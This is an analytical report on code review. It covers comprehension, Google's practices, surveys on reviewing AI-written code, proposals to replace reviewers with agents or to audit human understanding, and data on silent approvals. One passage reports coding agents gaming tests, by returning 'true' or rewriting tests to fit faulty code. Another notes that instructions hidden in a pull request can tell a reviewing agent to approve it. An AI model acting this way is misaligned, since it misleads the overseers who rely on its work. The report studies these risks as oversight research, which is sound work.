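Good reviewers do not always work this way. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues recruited most of their ten participants by asking companies and other developers to recommend great reviewers. In video calls of about an hour, the participants reviewed changes from their own queues while thinking aloud. The changes ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines, though the largest was mostly an automatically generated file.

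The researchers adapted a 1987 model by Stanley Letovsky, in which programmers combine what they already know with the information in front of them to form a mental model of some code, to describe code review. In 23 of the 25 sessions, the reviewer first gathered context from sources such as the title, the description and the ticket, and got an idea of how complex the change was. Reviewers often used this context to predict what the code would look like. One read a title about counting "lazy loads" (fetching data only when a program needs it), guessed that the author would count them for each request and log the number, and then found code that did so. Some reviewers also imagined an ideal solution. Reviewers then read the code, and in four sessions ran or tested it, comparing it with what they had expected or would have preferred.

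Reviewers mostly read small changes from top to bottom. They often split larger ones into pieces, reviewed the easy parts first, or started with the core of the change and followed its effects outwards. What they learned added to their knowledge of the system and made later reviews easier.

Expectations save reviewers a lot of effort. One reviewer saw "pretty much what I expected to see" and approved the change. But code can match an incomplete expectation. After reading Ines's title, Karl would have expected a comparison with the current time, and the diff contained one. He had no expectation about the reception screen, so he did not notice anything missing.

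Reviewers also differed in how much they set out to understand. Suppose that Ines replaces the clinic's entire booking calendar in a change of 2,000 lines. Karl could review it in any of the four scopes that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues distinguish:

- In a **full** review, he keeps going until he understands the whole change.
- In a **focused** review, he looks at one aspect, such as whether the overall design makes sense or whether the change protects patients' data.
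- In a **partial** review, he reads some sections, perhaps the calendar itself, and leaves out others, such as the reminder emails.
- In a **shallow** review, he gets a rough idea of the change and trusts the tests or another reviewer for the rest.

Complexity was a major reason reviewers did less than a full review. One participant, who had read only part of a change, said it was impossible to fit into their head. Another trusted the automated tests when a change was "really really big". Reviewers could also pay little attention to very small changes, because they thought not much could go wrong in a single line. Ines's three lines show why this is risky. Some reviewers stopped when they ran out of time or energy, or felt further comments would add little.

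Other reviewers left gaps in their understanding because they expected to return to the review. One was willing to leave a question open that day but needed an answer before approving. Some relied on colleagues. One participant who did not understand a piece of application code would work it out, ask about it, or leave it to another reviewer who could go deeper.

Most of these sensible reasons justify stopping for the day rather than approving the change. Only five of the 25 sessions ended in an approval. Three of the approved changes had 17 lines or fewer, and reviewers had already looked at the other two in an earlier round. The larger of those two had 421 lines. Its reviewer said he could skip files without comments on a return visit, but he still finished by reading the whole change from top to bottom. In this small sample, then, a partial review was usually a step towards a fuller one.

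The participant who trusted the tests on very big changes does seem to have meant approving them with a superficial understanding. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues did not count how many reviews fell into each scope or check whether the reviewers missed any faults, so we can't tell from their study how often incomplete reviews let a fault through. But the study makes it hard to dismiss every incomplete review as laziness, since people with a reputation for reviewing well do them deliberately.

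### Small changes and code owners at Google

Google has organised review so that one person can usually do it quickly. Sadowski and colleagues drew on records of nine million changes, 12 interviews and 44 survey responses. Google requires a review for every change, and its developers were merging about 20,000 changes a day. Most changes were small, and over a third touched only one file. Of all changes, 70% were merged within a day of going out for review.

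One approval is usually enough to meet the two requirements for a change. The ownership rule requires approval from an owner of the code, and the readability rule requires somebody to check that the code follows the company's conventions. Authors often meet one or both requirements themselves, so they need only one other person. The review tool suggests the smallest group that can approve every file in the change, and favours people who have recently edited or reviewed those files. Fewer than a quarter of changes have more than one reviewer. Automated checks catch many routine problems, so reviewers can consider whether the code is easy to understand and maintain.

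Abseil's *Critique*, a chapter about Google's review tool, lists a "foundation of trust" among the tool's guiding principles and says that review should empower colleagues and not slow them down. Google seems to have made reviews faster largely by making changes easier to understand, rather than by having reviewers settle for understanding less. Small changes contain less to understand, and people who recently worked on a file already know much of what they need. Sadowski and colleagues also describe understanding the code as "a major hurdle" in review, citing earlier studies and their own experience as engineers. Google's speed is therefore weak evidence that understanding matters little.

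The figures also do not show how well the arrangement catches bugs. All 44 survey respondents considered review at Google valuable, but only two said that the comments on their most recent change had found a bug. The researchers did not look for bugs that the reviewers had missed.

The arrangement also has a gap for changes like Ines's, because the tool looks for people who can approve the files a change edits, and Ines did not edit the reception screen. If the clinic had Google's rules, she would need approval from an owner of the calendar code but not from an owner of the reception code. The calendar's owner would be more likely than Karl to remember that reception uses the same function, but the rules would not require anyone to check.

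### When several people share the understanding

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the "collective comprehension" of the author and reviewers can matter more than whether any one reviewer understands everything. For the clinic's new calendar, Ines might explain the design, while a security specialist checks who can see patients' names and a colleague who maintains the reception screen checks that it still works. None of them understands all 2,000 lines, but together they may find more problems than three people who each read everything in a hurry.

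For partial understanding to be enough, the parts that people understand have to add up to the whole change, including how its parts affect each other. Each reviewer therefore needs to know what the others have covered. Suppose a change has three parts of equal length, and two reviewers each have time for two of them. They can cover everything if they divide the work, but if each independently picks two parts at random, there is a one in three chance that both skip the same part. The real risk is probably higher because people don't skip code at random. Both may avoid the most difficult part, or tire before they reach the last files. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers found fewer defects in the files that came last.

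Two reviewers who have read only part of a change can both approve it, each believing that the other has read the rest. Google's guidance, as summarised by the blog gu-log (2026), is that reviewers who have looked at only some files or one aspect of a change should say so. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues similarly recommend that review tools let reviewers state the scope of their review.

The bystander trial at Meta shows that no one in a group of reviewers may take responsibility for a change, but there the result was a delay, which code authors notice. When two people approve a change that neither has fully read, the change goes through on time, so waiting times don't show how often this happens.

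Authors and reviewers can also rely too much on each other. Ines may have assumed that Karl would spot any side effects, and Karl may have assumed that she had checked for them. In the survey by Greiler and colleagues, 83% of respondents said that having others review their changes made them more confident. That confidence could make authors less careful, although 76% said they were more thorough because they knew someone would review their code. People may overstate their own thoroughness, so the survey does not settle which effect is stronger.

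### What reviewers accept from people and from AI

A reviewer who relies on the author's understanding needs an author who has some, which is doubtful when a coding agent wrote the change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they review changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. Of these practitioners, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about both kinds of change, including what most often convinces them that they have checked enough to approve, and what they usually do when they run out of time to verify something that is probably not wrong:

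| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough to approve** | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| The explanation is convincing | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **When something remains uncertain** | | |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
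| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

More than 70% of respondents said they usually approve human-written changes on some basis other than their own reasoning. That fits the view that partial understanding can be enough, though a reviewer still has to understand a change fairly well to know which behaviour is risky and whether the tests cover it. For AI-written changes, most respondents wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves. Compared with their answers for human-written changes, 44 respondents switched from tests to their own reasoning and six switched the other way.

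Respondents still cared about tests. In a separate question about complicated logic, 65% said they would run or inspect the tests for an AI-written change, compared with 52% for a human-written one. But many no longer thought the tests were enough, and some complained in their comments that AI-written tests were superficial.

The other large difference was in how much respondents relied on the author. When checking complicated logic, 53% sometimes trusted a human author's reasoning, while only 15% would trust AI output because it passed the tests. Respondents were also less likely to seek clarification from the person who had instructed the AI (half would) than from a human author (71%). Unclear ownership was a reason for 29% to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one. One respondent explained that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent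 to appeal to".

Arguments for partial understanding usually depend on an unstated condition, which these answers make explicit. Reviewers can reasonably leave part of a change to someone else if that person understands it. If nobody does, the reviewers' combined understanding does not cover the whole change. But about half of the respondents gave the same basis for approval in both cases, so the stricter standard is far from universal.

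Rahman and colleagues asked people what they do but did not observe them doing it. Answering the same question about human and AI authors, one after the other, may also have encouraged respondents to describe a difference. The researchers cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code labeled as human- or AI-written. The label had no statistically detectable effect on their decisions, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Judging one short revision is a narrower task than reviewing a pull request. Still, reviewers may be less strict with complicated changes in practice than they say they are in a questionnaire.

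## Whether to replace human reviewers with agents or make them prove they understand

When a coding agent wrote a change, a reviewer may not be able to rely on anyone else to understand it. Two proposals from 2026 respond in opposite ways. In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that AI agents should take over most reviewing. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for AI-written work, and that the work stop if those people cannot explain it.

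Both proposals rest on the premise that an approval gives no assurance if the approver did not understand the change. Monperrus calls the assurance from such approvals "illusory" and concludes that teams should mostly stop asking people to approve changes. Bodkin and colleagues call the approvals "meaningless", but they conclude that organisations should make sure people understand what they approve.

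The premise is true of someone who approves a change without reading it. It is harder to apply to Karl, who understood the new lines but not their effect on the reception screen. His approval gave some assurance about those lines but none about the rest of the system.

### What agents would take over

Monperrus first claims that agents can serve every goal of code review faster and more cheaply than people. For finding defects, he cites their results on SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Agents resolve more than 80% of its tasks, while an early attempt with GPT-4 resolved about 1.7%. He also cites research that found a language model's review comments were often comparable to those of trained reviewers. He adds that an agent can read whole files, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function a change touches, while a human reviewer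 reads a diff.

This last point addresses one of the main complaints from Microsoft's engineers, who struggled to tell whether a change would break code elsewhere. An agent reviewing Ines's change could have searched for every use of `free_slots` and found the reception screen within seconds.

SWE-bench is weaker evidence. An agent in the benchmark starts with a description of a problem and succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. A reviewer does not know whether a change contains a problem, and the faults that matter most in review are the ones no test covers.

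Monperrus treats the other goals of review more briefly. Agents can enforce naming and other conventions that simpler tools miss, and they can check code for known types of vulnerability one at a time. To spread knowledge, they can write explanations and update the documentation whenever a change is merged. But explanations spread knowledge only if people read them, whereas reviewers usually have to learn something to do a review. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for them. He also lists awareness of colleagues' work as a goal of review but doesn't explain how agents would provide it.

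Monperrus's second claim is that having agents write code while people review it is "a dead end". Agents produce hundreds of lines of plausible code, and finding the subtle errors may require running all the tests or tracing how data moves through the program. Reviewers can't put that much effort into every change, so they approve changes because they look right and pass the tests. Agents also write changes faster than people can review them. The review queue grows until it limits how fast the whole team can work, and the pressure to clear it makes reviews even more superficial.

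The argument about the queue is simple arithmetic, at least for teams that keep their review standards and hire no more reviewers. The argument about rubber-stamping needs evidence of how people review agents' code, but the source Monperrus cites is a 2015 article, written years before coding agents existed. The practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed reported being stricter with AI-written changes than with human-written ones. They may be less strict than they say, but Monperrus offers no evidence of that.

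His third claim is that human review now costs more than it is worth for routine changes. As agents improve, fewer faults escape them that a person would have caught, while the person's time costs as much as before. He puts that time at 10% to 15% of developers' working hours and cites the Google study by Sadowski and colleagues. Their median of 2.6 hours a week is closer to 6.5% of a forty-hour week. (The burden may have grown since then: the median respondent to the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues at Microsoft reported six to ten hours.)

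Whether human review is worth the time depends on how many faults people catch that agents miss, and how much harm those faults would do. Monperrus estimates neither. Suppose the clinic merges 100 changes a month, Karl spends twelve minutes reviewing each, and he catches one fault a month that an agent missed. His twenty hours were well spent if the fault would have shown patients each other's medical records, but not if it was a misplaced button. Monperrus gives a good reason to expect human review to become less valuable as agents improve, but he does not show that it has already stopped being worth the time.

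### Which changes would still need a person

Monperrus would have agents approve most bug fixes, small features, dependency updates and refactoring. Instead of a colleague's approval, a team would require a report covering the tests, security scans, coding conventions and the agent's reasoning. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. They would also step in when an agent reported uncertainty or when a change depended on requirements that no agent had access to.

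So the title overstates the proposal, which is mainly about how to divide the work. That division depends on recognising a risky change before anyone has reviewed it. Ines's change was a three-line bug fix, which almost any rule would class as routine. Agents might also never have seen the requirement that receptionists be able to book urgent patients, in which case the reviewing agent would have had to detect that information was missing.

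This division is also in tension with the second claim. If people can't properly review long AI-written changes, it is odd to rely on them for the riskiest ones. Monperrus could fairly reply that people who review five changes a month have far more time for each than people who review a hundred. But reviewers also need to know the system already, and they gain some of that knowledge from earlier reviews. After a year of leaving routine changes to agents, Karl might have plenty of time for a high-risk change but know too little about the code to judge it.

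### A company that forbids human review

At least one team has gone further than Monperrus. StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, and its AI team forbids people to write or review code. StrongDM's chief technology officer published these rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) and makes no exception for high-risk code.

The team of three began in July 2025 and soon found that ordinary tests could not replace a reviewer. Its agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that only returned "true", which passes a narrow test without doing the work. An agent could also rewrite a test to fit its faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe how a user would complete a task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code the agents worked on. It also built imitations of services its software depends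 on, including Slack and Google Docs, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services. A language model can judge the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

A scenario in which a receptionist books a patient for half an hour from now would have exposed the fault in Ines's change, but thinking to write it takes the same knowledge that Karl lacked. StrongDM's method still relies on people understanding what users need, but no longer on their understanding the code. McCarthy gives no figures for how many faults reach customers, so his account shows that a company can work this way but not how reliable the resulting software is.

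### When the reviewer and the author are the same model

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), a commentary on StrongDM's rules, points out that the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. A second person is useful as a tester because they bring different assumptions and make different mistakes, while two copies of one model differ much less in both respects.

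For example, suppose the clinic's server is set to another time zone, so `now()` is an hour off. An agent that didn't consider this when writing Ines's change might miss it again when reviewing. Karl might miss it too, or he might remember the day every appointment reminder went out an hour late.

Monperrus discusses this danger for security flaws, where he suggests using models that specialise in security. For missed defects in general, he proposes that several independent agents, preferably based on different models, review each change and that it be merged only if they all agree. He also wants developers to train reviewing agents to admit when they don't know.

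How much the extra agents help depends on how independent their mistakes are. If each agent misses 10% of serious faults, and their misses are unrelated, all three miss only 0.1% of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of the faults each agent misses are ones that no current model notices, three agents together miss slightly over 5%, and adding a fourth hardly changes that. Requiring all three to agree also increases false alarms. If each agent independently objects to 10% of sound changes, at least one objects to 27% of them. If people have to settle those objections, some changes will again wait for human review.

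Monperrus cites no good estimate of the overlap for code review. He describes his work as a synthesis of existing evidence and presents no new experiment. In the Microsoft survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, but the survey has no comparable figure for human reviewers, who also miss a great deal.

Someone who submits a pull request can also hide instructions in it, perhaps in a comment, telling the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus grants that human reviewers do not have this problem and that no complete defence exists. His advice that teams treat it as a serious threat is sensible but does not solve it. A company whose code comes only from its own staff and agents has less to fear than an open-source project that accepts changes from strangers.

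### Examining the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues wrote their proposal for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues worry that AI will produce more than humans can oversee long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. A fault in the code that trains a model can also carry over into the model, where it may be hard to detect and expensive to correct.

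In a comprehension audit, auditors examine how well people understand a piece of work, and they inspect the work itself only to prepare their questions. They choose a "contribution", a unit of work with one purpose, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. A contribution may include hundreds of pull requests, which the auditors do not go through individually. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

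Auditors work inside the company for months and can do a limited number of audits. They can pick a contribution because it is important or new, because its part of the company has not been audited lately, or because there are signs of inattention, such as a drop in review comments. They should also choose some at random, so that they can estimate how common poor understanding is. If a fraction *p* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5% would.

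The auditors prepare in secret by studying the code, the design documents and the records of decisions. Unless they chose the contribution at random, they may then decide that an audit is unnecessary and explain why in a short report. Otherwise they call a meeting on such short notice that nobody has time to learn what they should already know. If the meeting does not take place in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

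The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and lasts at most about ninety minutes. The contributors explain what they made, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. If they learned something only after finishing the work, they have to say so. At least one person has to know the answer for each important aspect, so nobody has to understand everything. Fagan's inspections at IBM also made someone explain a program aloud, but to help a team find errors, while these audits test whether the team understands its own work.

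How much the contributors have to know depends on the subject:

| Tier | Subjects | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how they carried out the work | Thorough knowledge |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models, root causes of a model's behaviour | No more than the field as a whole knows |

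The limited tier addresses the objection that nobody fully understands how large AI models work. Engineers can still explain the code that trains a model and the reasons for its design.

The auditors then pass the contribution, pass it with conditions, or fail it. They fail it if they find even one critical gap. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of everything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the contributors have closed the gap and the auditors have verified this. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Contributors can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for a failure, because people who fear punishment would have more reason to hide what they don't know.

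### Two invented audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which they drafted with an AI model. In one, five people are responsible for a program that tries many ways of training a model and automatically passes the best result to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of it. Colleagues reviewed every pull request, and all the tests passed.

The team leader describes the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the leader replies that the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones on tests it never completed. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the contribution fails.

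In the other case, an engineer got a strange result on one test of a model, ran the test again under different conditions, and reported the second result. Under questioning, the engineer lists three possible causes of the first result, explains that investigating them would have delayed a release, and admits having no good justification for discarding the first result. The analysis was flawed, but the contribution passes because the engineer understood what had happened and what remained unknown.

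The two cases show that the audit can pass a team that made a mistake and could fail a team whose code happened to work. In the first case, the auditor would have found the fault only because they knew which question to ask.

### A minimum level of understanding

The idea of a minimum that people must keep comes partly from Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who call it the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They define it as the least understanding of a task that someone needs in a given role to oversee AI assistance meaningfully and to be accountable for the result. It requires three abilities, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another:

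- **Verification:** checking an output beyond whether it looks plausible, for example by finding a contradiction in it.
- **Reconstruction:** working out the reasoning behind it again, under time pressure and without the AI.
- **Boundary awareness:** recognising when information is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping to get help.

Karl could verify the lines he read, but he lacked boundary awareness because he did not realise that he knew nothing about who else used the function. A programmer above the threshold needs to know the code's assumptions, what must always remain true, and how the code can fail, but does not need to remember the syntax of a language or be able to write the code by hand.

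Lin and colleagues propose testing this without AI assistance. For programmers, they suggest diagnosing a deliberately planted bug, explaining the code's assumptions line by line, or tracing the cause of a past failure. They expect a team below the threshold to respond to every fault by handing it back to the AI.

Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight collapses suddenly once people's understanding falls below some threshold. While the AI works well, nobody notices the decline, because people can finish their work without understanding it. Then something unusual happens and nobody can work out what went wrong. More reliable AI could make this worse, since people would get less practice at dealing with failures. The argument is plausible, and research on automation in other fields points the same way, but theirs is a position paper and they did not measure anyone's understanding. They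 give no evidence that such a threshold exists in software teams, or where it would be.

### Rules that require review without testing it

Other organisations ask developers to understand a change but do not test whether they do. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, asks for a human owner for every AI-written change. Approval is supposed to mean that the developer "has reviewed and understood the change", and an AI's approval cannot replace the developer's. OWASP also warns that tests provide no independent assurance if the same agent wrote them and the code. The guidance is binding only if an employer or project adopts it.

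Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used operating system, settled its policy on AI-written contributions by a vote that closed on 28 August 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) offered eight proposals, ranging from a ban to permission with conditions. The ban failed, with 144 votes for it and 257 for rejecting every proposal. The winning text expects contributors to "understand, review, test, and, where appropriate, modify" AI output before they use it. Disclosing AI use is voluntary. Two losing proposals went further and expected contributors to be able to justify or defend their changes.

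Newman and colleagues describe both OWASP and Debian as requiring human review of all pull requests. That is accurate for OWASP, but Debian asks contributors to review their own AI-assisted work and does not require a second person to review it. Under Debian's rule, Ines would have to understand her change, but she would not need a reviewer like Karl.

These rules are easy to adopt and make clear who is responsible, but nobody can tell from an approval whether a developer followed them. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* cites an analysis of more than 300 repositories by the company OX Security, which found AI-written code no worse line for line than human-written code. The problem was its volume, because reading and discussing code are the first steps that teams drop. This is Monperrus's second claim, and a rule that only restates the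 duty to understand does not address it. Audits at least create a chance that developers who approve code without understanding it will be found out.

### What audits cost and whether they work

For a trial at one AI company, Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. These figures exclude the auditors' first two weeks of training and the work of giving them access. A company that spends billions on AI can easily afford this, but the clinic could not, and Bodkin and colleagues think the method would be hard to extend beyond the leading companies. Finding suitable auditors may be harder than paying for them, since they need to know as much as the people they question and should not depend on the company for income.

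Sampling saves effort but leaves most work without an examination. It can affect the rest only if people prepare in case they are examined. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. The same may happen with code, though the experiment did not involve programmers.

The pass mark is also hard to define. A contribution passes if the contributors show "minimal acceptable understanding" and fails if there is a "significant" gap. Two auditors could easily disagree about whether not knowing what happens to unfinished runs is significant. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading guidelines immature and would want auditors to agree at least 90% of the time in the trial. But auditors can agree on a standard that is too low, or so high that it stops work for no benefit. Lin and colleagues don't set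 a numerical pass mark either. Choosing one sensibly would require finding out how much understanding people need to catch or repair serious faults.

Nobody seems to have tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues list the lack of practical experience as a limitation, and they know of no company developing advanced AI that must show its staff understand their work to continue. They do report fewer human review comments per line of code in open-source AI projects, which is evidence of the problem but doesn't show that audits would fix it. Conditions for a trial have improved because Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

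Even the proposed trial could show only that audits are practical, not that they make anything safer. Bodkin and colleagues plan to record how many gaps the auditors find, whether the auditors agree, how long the work takes and what participants think of it. They do not plan to compare audited teams with others to see which release fewer faults or recover from them faster. If the auditors found no gaps, that could mean that the staff understood their work or that the audit was bad at detecting ignorance, and they admit that the trial could not distinguish the two.

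Both proposals therefore lack the experiment that would support them most directly. For Monperrus, that experiment would compare the faults that get through agent review with those that get through human review. For Bodkin and colleagues, it would compare teams that face audits with teams that do not.

### Correct code, control and accountability

Suppose the first of these experiments showed that agents catch every fault that careful reviewers catch, and many more. Anyone who wants reviewers to understand changes only so that the code will be correct would then have enough reason to replace them with agents. Monperrus reasons this way about most changes. He lists the purposes of review and asks whether people or agents serve them better, and he values people's understanding mainly as knowledge that agents can supply on demand.

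Lin and colleagues would still object, because they want people to be able to take over when the AI fails, even if it rarely does. Bodkin and colleagues ask who could stop a dangerous course of AI development, and on what grounds. They treat understanding as necessary for control. This argument is especially strong at an AI company, where the agents that write and review the code may be the systems people are trying to keep in check, so an agent's approval can't show that people are in control.

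Bodkin and colleagues would stop requiring human understanding if somebody made a strong case, backed by evidence, that AI systems were safe without it. Their disagreement with Monperrus is therefore partly about the burden of proof. He thinks teams need a good reason to keep human review, while they think companies need a good reason to stop relying on human understanding.

Accountability is a separate matter. It can mean paying for damage, or being able to explain what happened and why the decision was reasonable at the time. A court can hold a company liable for a product that none of its employees understands, although Stanford Law School argues that it is unclear under existing law and contracts who should pay when no human has looked at the code. The second kind of accountability does require understanding, so a person who signs off on code without understanding it can take the blame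 but cannot explain the decision.

Monperrus accepts that a person must be responsible where regulations require it, but otherwise prefers to treat agent review like any other automated check. Lin and colleagues hold that an organisation may make people responsible only for what they can check and influence. If nobody can meet that threshold, the organisation should redesign the work, narrow the person's role, or move the responsibility to whoever set things up that way. The last option is compatible with agent review. The clinic's manager could take responsibility for letting agents approve all routine changes, without claiming that Karl has read them.

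The two proposals therefore conflict less in practice than in principle. An AI company could let agents review every pull request and still require its engineers to explain the whole system to an auditor, since the audit tests what people understand, not how they learned it. The engineers would have to learn the system without reviewing code, and neither proposal gives much detail on how.

The value of control also depends on what happens when it fails. If the clinic's agents break the booking site and cannot repair it, the receptionists can use a paper diary while someone restores last week's version. The clinic might reasonably accept that risk in return for faster and perhaps better reviews. A company that sells security software, or trains a model that will help build the next one, may have no earlier version it can safely restore.

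## How often changes are approved without close reading

Monperrus believes that people now approve many changes without understanding them, as do Bodkin and colleagues. If such approvals were rare, it would be hard to justify replacing or auditing reviewers. Nobody has directly measured how common these approvals are. Researchers have instead counted the traces that reviewers leave in review tools and asked reviewers how carefully they work.

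### What researchers can count

Most of the evidence uses one of four measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Human review coverage | Changes that at least one person other than the author reviewed | One click on "Approve" is enough |
| Substantive review | Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | The comment may be about a name or a blank line |
| Silent approval | Changes that a human approved without writing anything | The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong |
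| Self-reported thoroughness | What reviewers say about their own care | People don't notice everything they fail to understand |

None of these is a measure of comprehension. Karl's review of Ines's change would count as both human and substantive, because he asked about the number of hours. He could also honestly have called it thorough, since he had read all three new lines. A colleague from reception who tried the booking screen, found that it worked and approved the change without comment would score worse than Karl on the second measure, despite understanding more.

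Programmers often approve a change with the letters LGTM, for "looks good to me", and some researchers call a superficial review an "LGTM smell". Software cannot easily detect such reviews, so *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) uses a lack of comments as a stand-in. The study compares reviews with and without comments in five large projects, on the hypothesis that those without are more likely to be superficial. That is plausible on average, but it doesn't show that any particular approval without comments was superficial.

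### Silent approval is older than coding agents

*prs merged after minimal review*, an analysis by Graphite, which sells a review tool, covers pull requests merged from January 2023 onwards. Reviewers approved 49% of them without comment. The rate was lower among people who contribute code regularly. In that group, reviewers approved 52% of merged changes with some text or after asking for changes, and in 8.4% several reviewers approved and none wrote anything. Each reviewer could most easily have assumed that another had read the change in those 8.4%.

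The company in the next study had a similar rate of silent approval, about half of all changes, before AI wrote much of its code. The median change was then 35 lines long, and a reviewer who knows the code may well have nothing to say about 35 good lines. A high rate of silent approval is therefore normal, and it is more informative to see how the rate shifts when reviewers have far more to review.

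### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, about twice as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled roughly 90% of all changes as AI-written.

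Over the same period, review changed as follows:

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Agent review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes as before without commenting.

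He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found no evidence that reviewers approved AI-written changes without close reading. After the goal took effect, reviewers were about as likely to look at a change with the AI label as at one without it. They wrote about 9% more comments on the labelled changes and took about 20% longer from their first review to the merge. The labelled changes may have been harder in ways the researchers could not measure. However, human review became less common for all changes, whether people or AI had written them.

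Part of the decline was also deliberate. Late in the period, the company decided that some changes didn't need human review and began sending them through agent review and automatic approval. These were therefore not cases of a reviewer approving a change without reading it. The company had partly adopted the arrangement that Monperrus recommends.

This kept the company's work moving, but it did not make human review faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a substantive review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all changes, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell, as fewer changes went through substantive review. This is good evidence that human reviewers' capacity was limiting the company's speed, but it doesn't show how much of their time went into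 understanding the code.

### From percentages to numbers of changes

Falling percentages can give the impression that people reviewed less than before. Because the total tripled, they in fact reviewed more. He and colleagues don't report the number of changes in each group, but a rough calculation from their percentages and their growth figure gives the following, for every 100 changes in early 2025:

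| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9.0 times |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| All changes | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

The number of changes that no second person reviewed grew about ninefold, while the number that received a human comment grew by about two thirds.

The calculation assumes that the starting percentages apply to early 2025, because the growth figure compares April 2026 with January to April 2025. He and colleagues don't state which months the starting percentages describe. Among merged changes, the substantive share had peaked at about 48% before the goal was set. If 48% were the starting point, the number of substantively reviewed changes would have grown by only about a third. The figures for individual reviewers roughly match the table. If there were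 1.5 times as many reviewers and each commented as often as before, there would be about 1.5 times as many commented reviews. If each reviewer also gave twice as many silent approvals as before, the total number of silent approvals would triple.

The same numbers give a rough range for the share of changes that went in without a close reading by a second person. If everyone who reviewed a change read it closely, that share was 11% at the start and 32% at the end. If only reviewers who commented did, it was 61% at the start and 79% at the end. These ranges are too wide to establish how common superficial approval is, but the increase is more certain. If reviewers who approved without commenting were about as careful at the end as at the start, the share rose by 18 to 21 percentage points, however careful they were.

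Other companies may see a different pattern. This one was unusually keen on AI and measured its goal by the number of merged changes, which gave everyone a reason to get changes merged. At a company like Google, where every change needs a review, the same pressure would more likely lead to quick approvals, which are harder to detect than skipped reviews.

### Reverts did not rise

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. One might expect it to rise if careless approvals were letting many more faults through. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-labelled changes soon after merging them. Authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost as much, so they seem simply to have been busier.

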